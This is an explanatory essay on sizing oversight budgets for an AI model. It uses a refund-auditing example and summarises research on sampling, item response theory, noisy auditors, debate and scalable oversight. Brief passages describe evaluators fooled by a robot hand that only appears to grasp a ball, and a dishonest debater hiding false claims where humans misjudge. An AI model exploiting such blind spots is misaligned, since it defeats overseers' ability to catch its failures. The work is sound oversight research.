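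### When the surrogate is wrong

Berrada and colleagues' method did worse than random choice in one test, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on sentences from film reviews, with the same model as its own surrogate. After 400 labels, the method's squared error was 3.4 times as high as with random choice.

The main cause was wrong labels in the dataset. The researchers inspected the 45 sentences with the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabeled. Because the model was confident about these sentences, the method was unlikely to select them, but when it did select one, it gave the large loss a large weight. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. But a real mistake made with full confidence has the same effect on the estimate, so an overseer who removes high-loss items may remove the most important failures.

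Choosing queries with a weak surrogate can also be worse than choosing them at random. The 7-billion-parameter Llama surrogate got only 42% of MMLU questions right. When Berrada and colleagues used it to test the larger model, the squared error after 400 labels was 30% higher than with random choice.

Confident mistakes are a particular problem for an overseer looking for unexpected failures. Suppose the refund assistant gets 200 of the 20,000 claims wrong, all of them in Welsh. The surrogate rates Welsh claims as safe, so each is a tenth as likely to be selected as in a random draw. Two hundred random audits have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, but 200 chosen audits have only an 18% chance.

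Over many audits, the weighted estimate would still average to the true 1%, but the retailer runs only one. In 82% of cases the estimate is zero. A single error counts as ten and raises it to 5%.

Berrada and colleagues suggest judging the precision of a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted results and measuring how much the estimate varies. In their experiments, intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time. Resampling doesn't help with the Welsh claims, because if every audit so far has been clean, every resample will be clean too.

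Drawing half of the audits at random is a simple safeguard. It raises the chance of finding a Welsh error in 200 audits to 67% and keeps every weight at or below 2. In general, if a share λ of the audits is random, no weight exceeds 1/λ. For rare errors, the squared error is then at most about 1/λ times that of fully random choice, however bad the surrogate is. With λ = 0.5, a useless surrogate can at worst double the number of audits needed, and a good one can still reduce it. If 299 of the audits are random and clean, they also support the usual 1% limit on the error rate, however the others are chosen.

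Both methods already include such a safeguard. Berrada and colleagues raise every item's chance of selection to at least a tenth of what it would be under random choice. The Welsh claims had that same chance, so this is weak protection against rare failures. Liu and colleagues use a constant in their allocation formula that keeps every question's chance at about 60% or more of the random level. This avoids extreme weights but also limits how much a good surrogate can save.

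### Ranking models with a few questions

Much larger savings are possible if the aim is to rank models. An overseer who has tested many models on the same questions knows which questions separate good models from bad ones. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, describes this with a few numbers. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates models of different ability. In a safety test, the probability that the model responds safely is

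P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The information that a response gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). For equal a, a prompt that the model fails half the time is about 25 times as informative as one that it fails 1% of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this to select questions for each language model based on its earlier answers.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks. They fitted a and b on most of the models and then ranked ten others, aiming for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. On the benchmarks where the method could reach this correlation, it needed at most 20% of the prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed about six of the 5,694 prompts.

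These savings are relative to running the whole benchmark, which is rarely necessary for a rough ranking. A random sample of 100 prompts measures any model's score with a standard error of at most 5 points. The method also needs a lot of initial data. Fitting the AIR-Bench numbers took about 410,000 responses from 72 other models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar savings from another adaptive method, ATLAS. The paper also cites work that uses item response theory to find wrongly labelled questions, which could help with datasets like the film reviews.

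Adaptive tests have their own form of selection bias. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that an average score on a subset of questions depends on how difficult those questions are. If a test keeps choosing prompts near each model's limit, a safe model and an unsafe one will both fail about half of them. Item response theory corrects for this using estimates of difficulty, so the result is only as accurate as those estimates. Correcting with importance weights doesn't require an accurate surrogate, though a bad one makes the weights vary more.

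An overseer can't use such a ranking to show that a model rarely fails. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which separates them clearly but doesn't measure how often any of them will fail in use. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets of prompts, discarding any prompt on which nearly all the models behaved alike. If a new model has a fault that none of the earlier ones had, the prompts that would reveal it may be among those discarded.

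### Choosing what a person should demonstrate

An overseer can also choose which situations to ask a human expert about. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system watches an expert to infer what reward they are pursuing, and can then work out its own policy, called the apprentice policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAC-EIG, a rule for choosing the state in which the expert should give the next demonstration.

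The expert takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term value, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The apprentice policy takes the action most likely to be best in each state. Its regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy, and the aim is to keep regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For every state and every alternative action, the apprentice may lose nothing by not taking the alternative, lose less than (1 − γ)ε, or lose more. Here γ is the discount applied to rewards one step later, and losses of (1 − γ)ε at every step add up to ε. Let E be the full list of these classifications. PAC-EIG chooses the starting state s that maximises

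I(demonstration; E | s, earlier demonstrations).

The rule chooses queries by their expected information gain about the apprentice's mistakes instead of about the reward. Once the apprentice has learned to avoid a state, finding out exactly how bad that state is adds nothing to that gain.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that until some policy meets the target, there is always a state where a demonstration is expected to provide at least

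δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

nats of information, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The uncertainty about E is at most ln 3 × SA(A − 1) nats, and dividing this by the minimum gain limits the expected number of demonstrations. In a 10 × 10 grid with β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, and assuming four actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.5 trillion.

In their experiment on a grid of that size, about 50 queries were enough. Each cell had a random reward, the agent could start from only two cells, and the researchers repeated the experiment 16 times. The successful rule was a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice visits often. It had reached zero regret and met the target by step 50. The original PAC-EIG did no better than a rule that seeks information about the reward, or than ActiveVaR, an earlier rule that queries the state where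 the apprentice's loss could plausibly be largest.

On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR performed about as well as both new information-based rules. Knowing which states matter therefore helped most when there were many states the apprentice would never visit.

Another earlier rule queries the states where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. One test environment contained a jail cell where every action has the same result, so the expert acts at random there. Its actions in the jail are hard to predict but uninformative, like the answers to Christiano's coin-toss questions. The rule kept selecting the jail, and the learner gained nothing useful from the demonstrations. With the information-based rules, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

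If people find a task difficult to demonstrate, an overseer can instead ask them which of two recorded attempts they prefer. Bajgar and colleagues note that each comparison generally provides less information than a demonstration. A comparison gives at most one bit, while a five-step demonstration with four possible actions at each step could give up to ten. Choosing which pairs to compare can also lead to the jail problem if the overseer already knows that the person is indifferent between the two attempts.

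## Setting an oversight budget with overseers who make mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that the refund auditor is always right. Real auditors misread files and get tired, and some frauds fool all of them. The number of extra checks needed depends on whether their mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Random mistakes

Suppose an auditor gives the right yes/no answer 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent. Random mistakes account for h(0.2) = 0.72 bits of each answer, which leaves at most 0.28 bits about the true function instead of 1. The minimum number of answers is therefore about 3.6 times as large. By Fano's inequality, identifying the correct threshold among 1,024 with a 5% chance of error takes at least 34 answers.

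Binary search with a majority vote at each step, as described earlier, takes far more audits than the minimum. It needs 15 a step, or 150 in all, to keep the chance of error below 5%. A search that keeps a probability for every possible threshold and updates them all after each answer gets closer to the minimum, because it doesn't require near-certainty at every step.

An answer that is right only 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits, which multiplies the minimum by 34. The overseer's accuracy can fall as the system under review improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. Each side has a chess-style Elo rating that rises with its general capability between a lower and an upper plateau. On the usual Elo scale, an overseer rated 400 points below the system wins one game in eleven. A budget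 worked out for one model may therefore be much too small for its successor.

One approach is to build a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Adding links narrows the capability gap between neighboring models, but it also adds steps that can fail. If each of five links independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 77% chance. Engels and colleagues calculate the number of links that maximizes the chance that the whole chain holds.

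Random mistakes by the auditor also make the test that passes a system after 299 clean audits unusable. An auditor who is wrong 20% of the time will report errors in 20% of a perfect assistant's decisions, and in 20.6% of the decisions of one that errs on 1% of claims. Telling the two assistants apart takes about 49,000 audits, and the retailer must also know the auditor's error rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

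A second review is a faster solution. Suppose an expert who is always right takes ten times as long as an ordinary auditor and reviews only the decisions that the auditor marks as wrong. If the assistant errs on 1% of claims, each audit has a 0.8% chance of producing a confirmed error, so 373 ordinary audits without a confirmed error give the usual 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For a nearly perfect assistant, the expert would review about 75 of those decisions. The whole process would take as long as about 1,120 ordinary audits, compared with 2,990 if the expert checked all 299 claims.

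### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was grasping the ball and approved. A hundred evaluators watching from the same camera would probably have made the same mistake.

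Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many queries such feedback requires. The model has two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better on a share α of contexts. In those contexts, a human comparison points to one world with probability ½ + ε and to the other with probability ½ − ε. Elsewhere it is a coin toss. If choosing the wrong world's policy costs γ on average, then after n queries some world leaves an expected loss of at least

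(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε), or about 8ε².

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, getting the loss down to 1% of γ takes at least 4,000 queries.

Now suppose a flag marks the contexts where the two worlds differ. The overseer can ignore the rest and take a majority vote on the flagged ones. The vote needs ln(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels to reduce the loss to η, or about 230 here. The overseer still must search 1/α contexts to find each flagged one, about 23,000 in all. Both the lower bound and this total grow as 1/(αε²), so the flag reduces the number of human labels by a factor of about 1/α but doesn't shorten the search.

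The flag must also be accurate. If it misses half of the relevant contexts, the search takes twice as long. False alarms are worse, because each one adds a vote that is equally likely to go either way. When only one flagged context in ten is relevant, the vote needs 100 times as many labels.

Gaikwad's definition of biased feedback creates a further problem. People favour the better action 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, but which action is better also changes between the worlds. If there are only two actions, A and B, people therefore choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, and no number of labels can tell the worlds apart. The proof assumes that the labels differ between the worlds, so its bounds apply to an overseer whose answers are weak evidence of a known kind, not to one with a hidden bias. Against a hidden bias, a flag helps only by showing where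 to get other evidence, such as from an auditor who reads Welsh.

Lang and Forré propose using knowledge of what the evaluators believe. They assume that an evaluator's score is the sum of the values of features, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Suppose an evaluator gives 12 points to a video in which they believe the hand is near the ball and grasping it, and 2 points to one in which they believe it is only near. Grasping is then worth 10 points, even if the hand never grasped anything. With k features and exact scores, k videos are enough to determine the features' values if the evaluator's beliefs about the videos are linearly independent. If the evaluator believes in every video that the hand is both near and grasping, no number of videos can separate the two values. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to represent human beliefs, but they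 haven't tested this.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that more labels may not help at all beyond some point. The paper treats the human as a communication channel. What a person wants becomes a judgement, limited by their attention, and then a signal, limited by what they can express. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of M different things, and the signal carries at most C bits about which. Acting on the wrong one costs at least ε + Δ. Fano's inequality then gives

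expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M).

With M = 1,024 and one yes/no answer that is 80% reliable, the expected loss is at least 87% of the loss from acting on the wrong target. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula.

The number is missing because the model draws a new target for each signal. The system can learn from earlier cases how to interpret signals, but not what this person wants. This assumption may suit an assistant whose users each type one short request. But the retailer's refund policy stays the same over thousands of audits, so the information from repeated answers adds up. After 33 answers, C reaches 9 bits and the lower limit on the loss disappears. Gaikwad also assumes a single fixed unknown, which is why the loss there can fall exponentially with more queries.

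### Cheap labels and expensive ones

The retailer's 200 hours of auditing a month could cover 200 claims at an hour each or 20,000 at 36 seconds each. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that this kind of choice is the central one. People could understand almost any single action by an early transformative AI system if they spent a whole project's budget on it. But they must oversee many actions, so they may not have enough time to understand a subtle one, even if they could understand it given longer.

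Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput from latency. A team may produce too few labels, or produce them too late for an agent waiting for permission to act.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off between the number of labels and their quality. They trained Meta's Llama-3 8B to answer yes/no questions, first on unreliable labels and then on correct ones. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and an unreliable one $0.10. The table gives averages over three tasks.

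| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

In the best mix, about half of the money went to cheap labels at a budget of $257, but only about 4% at $1,025. Cheap labels were right often enough to improve the model at first, but adding more soon helped little. Selecting the examples with the least confident model predictions for correct labelling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made no difference at the other budgets in the table.

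The experiment gives some support to Shlegeris's suggestion about larger models. On questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. The researchers call this weak evidence, partly because they had to train the OpenAI model differently.

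The cheap labels came from a small model trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost more than any budget in the table. This model stands in for a hurried human, who may make different mistakes. The results also concern training, where a model can learn the right pattern despite some wrong labels. But in an audit, an error the auditor overlooks stays undetected, so cheap checks are mainly useful for deciding what an expert should look at.

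### Judging parts of an answer

Suppose the assistant writes a ten-part report on a disputed claim. It could write each part in eight ways, only one of them right. If the auditor can only say whether the whole report is right, the answer is almost always no, and finding the right version among 8¹⁰ takes about half a billion judgements on average. If the auditor judges each part separately, 70 judgements are always enough.

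Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that dividing a task into levels could make oversight easier. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where people can judge only outputs below a certain size. If people give numerical scores, scoring the parts is enough for the learner's average regret to approach zero. If people only say which of two outputs is better, the learner needs comparisons at both the high and the low level, because comparisons within each part show which version of that part is best, but not whether a better first part is worth a worse second one.

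Debate can further reduce the number of human judgements. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation of 1,024 steps. Checking each step separately takes 1,024 judgements. An auditor who can judge 32 steps at a time needs 33, including one for how the parts fit together. In a debate, one system states the result after step 512 and an opponent says whether it is correct. If the opponent accepts it, the dispute must be in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They then repeat this on the disputed half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and a person judges only that step.

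*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) notes that in the original version of debate, the number of messages can grow exponentially with input length. In a later version it grows polynomially, but tasks whose solution has no transcript short enough for people to verify are excluded. Debate also requires a correct and unbiased judge. Fifteen people could vote on the final step to guard against random mistakes, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous in debate than in a random audit. If people consistently misjudge one step in 100, a randomly checked step has a 1% chance of being one they misjudge, whereas a dishonest debater can place its false claim in such a step every time.

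The honest side must also be able to find the error. In a comment on Shlegeris's essay, Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, points to "obfuscated arguments", which are so complicated that an honest debater may know they contain a flaw but be unable to find it. Counting human judgements doesn't capture this problem.

### Many objectives and many people

Nayebi also asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about several objectives. There are N agents, each with private information, and M objectives. For each objective, every two agents must end up with estimates within ε of each other, with high probability. Nayebi gives a lower bound on the order of

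M N² log(1/ε) bits.

In the proof, each agent has a private number for each objective, and the objective is the scaled sum of the agents' numbers. For two agents to agree on one objective to within 0.01, one must send the other about five bits. The numbers for different objectives are unrelated, so ten objectives take about 50 bits. A person who is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits per yes/no answer, so 50 bits takes roughly 180 answers.

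The factor of N² doesn't follow from this argument, because the proof adds up the bits needed for every pair of agents as if nothing one agent learned could be useful to another. By that count, 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and need about 25,000 bits. But 99 agents could each send a rounded number to the remaining one, which adds them up and sends everyone the total. With 14 bits per message, this takes fewer than 2,800 bits for the same accuracy. In this example, communication grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not its square.

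Nayebi proves that a conversation of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages is always enough, where D is the number of possible states of a task. A task described by 100 yes/no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The term with D covers the messages used to reach a common prior, since the agents may start with different beliefs. If two agents already share a prior, an earlier result shows that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough, whatever D is. D appears only in the upper bound, so a shorter conversation might be enough, although Nayebi calls the dependence on D a barrier to alignment.

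### How many requirements to check

A retailer usually has more than one requirement for its assistant. It may want few wrong decisions overall, but also few on expensive claims and few on claims in Welsh. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat each requirement as a combination of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. They assume a distribution over requirements and ask whether a system that meets the training requirements will also meet new ones. They call this framework *Aligned-PAC learning*.

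Their example is a self-driving car that imitates human drivers. A model could improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more precisely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. If hazard avoidance is a separate requirement, better ordinary driving can't make up for failing it.

To test a finished system, an overseer draws requirements at random and checks the system on new examples of each. The system passes if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement drawn. Suppose the overseer wants 95% confidence that the system exceeds the threshold by more than 10 percentage points on at most 5% of requirements. If the system exceeds the threshold by that much on a requirement, 35 examples will fail to reveal it at most half the time. If this is true of more than 5% of requirements, each random draw has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing a violation. The chance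 of finding no violation in 120 draws is then below 5%, since 0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.048. With 35 examples for each of the 120 requirements, the test takes 4,200 checks.

The method needs few examples per requirement because it doesn't have to catch every violation. But a good system can fail the test. A system that never errs always passes, but for other systems the inequality behind the test guarantees a 95% chance of passing only if they beat every threshold by about 33 points.

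Measuring how much worse a system does on new requirements than on its training requirements takes far more work. The simplest estimator in the paper needs about 14,000 new requirements and 560,000 examples to be accurate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. A better one checks most requirements on only an example or two and a few in more depth, so the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is the target accuracy. In the worst case, no method can improve on 1/ε² for either the number of requirements or the number of examples.

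As with random audits of a finished system, these numbers don't depend on the hypothesis class. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must meet in training before it can be expected to meet others. They also point out that the guarantee depends on how the requirements are generated. A thousand near-duplicate requirements could all miss the same problem. If 100 equally likely requirements include one about Welsh, a system that fails only that one has a 1% failure rate, well within the 5% tolerance.

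Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, count examples for a single unknown standard. A model writes k candidate replies to each prompt, and a learner has to pick a good one. People have marked the replies to earlier prompts as good or bad. The *alignment dimension* d is the largest number of pairs of replies for which the class of possible standards allows every pattern of answers to the question of which reply in each pair is good and which is bad. Learning is possible exactly when d is finite. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it takes at most

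(k²/ε) × (d + ln(1/δ))

prompts. The factor k² arises because the learner compares every pair of candidates and picks the one that wins most often, so it must get nearly all comparisons between good and bad replies right.

The alignment dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose each question has two possible replies. The cautious one is always acceptable, while the direct one is acceptable for some questions and not others, in no particular pattern. The VC dimension is infinite, since no finite number of labels would show exactly which direct replies are acceptable. But if every list of candidate replies contains at least one acceptable reply, the alignment dimension is 0, because the learner can pick the cautious reply when it is listed and the direct reply when it isn't.

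The bound is large for less convenient classes. If the model writes a good reply at least 30% of the time and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 13 candidates per prompt. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 44,000 prompts. The learner in the proof uses only two labels per prompt, so people would have to judge about 88,000 replies. But the paper's lower bound, d/(4k²), is less than one prompt here, so the number needed could be much smaller. The theory also assumes that the labels are never wrong.

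### Spending 10,000 checks

Suppose the retailer can pay for 10,000 ordinary checks. As before, ordinary auditors make random errors 20% of the time, and an expert review costs as much as ten ordinary checks. The expert reviews every decision that an ordinary auditor marks as wrong. When the assistant makes few errors, checking one claim therefore costs as much as about three ordinary checks on average. The retailer could divide the budget as follows.

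| Part | Cost | What it pays for | What it can certify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | 400 | 400 wrong decisions, slipped in among the ordinary auditors' files | The share of such errors that auditors miss, to within about 4 points |
| Searches for failures | 1,596 | Two claims of each of 266 kinds | A 96% chance of catching any listed kind that the assistant always gets wrong |
| Contested claims | 2,000 | 200 expert reviews, ten in each of 20 product categories | Each category's threshold, to within 0.1% of its claims, if the right rule is a threshold |
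| Random audits | 6,000 | 2,000 claims | An error rate below 0.19% at 95% confidence, if the expert confirms no errors |

The planted errors measure how often the auditors miss mistakes. If the auditors turn out to miss 24% instead of 20%, the limit from the random audits rises only to 0.20%. But if they miss every planted error in Welsh, their mistakes aren't random, and Welsh claims should go straight to an expert who reads the language.

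The searches cover many kinds of claim but check only a few claims of each, because a complete failure is easy to detect once someone checks the right kind. If the assistant gets half the claims of some kind wrong, checking two has only a 64% chance of revealing the problem. A search that finds no failures also gives no evidence about kinds of claim that aren't on the list. However, if the retailer draws the 266 kinds at random from a much longer list, it can use the reasoning of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua. Finding no failures would then show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant fails completely on fewer than 1.2% of the kinds on the longer list.

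For the contested claims, the expert runs a binary search in each category. The retailer then compares the resulting rules with the assistant's recorded decisions, as before. If the right rule isn't a threshold, these 200 reviews show only the right decisions on those 200 claims.

Spending the whole budget on random audits would cover 3,333 claims and lower the limit on the error rate from 0.19% to 0.11%. That is a small gain for giving up the other three parts, unless the retailer cares only about the average.

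The retailer should run the random audits last. If the searches or contested claims reveal a failure, the developers will probably change the assistant, and any random audits already done would not cover the new version.
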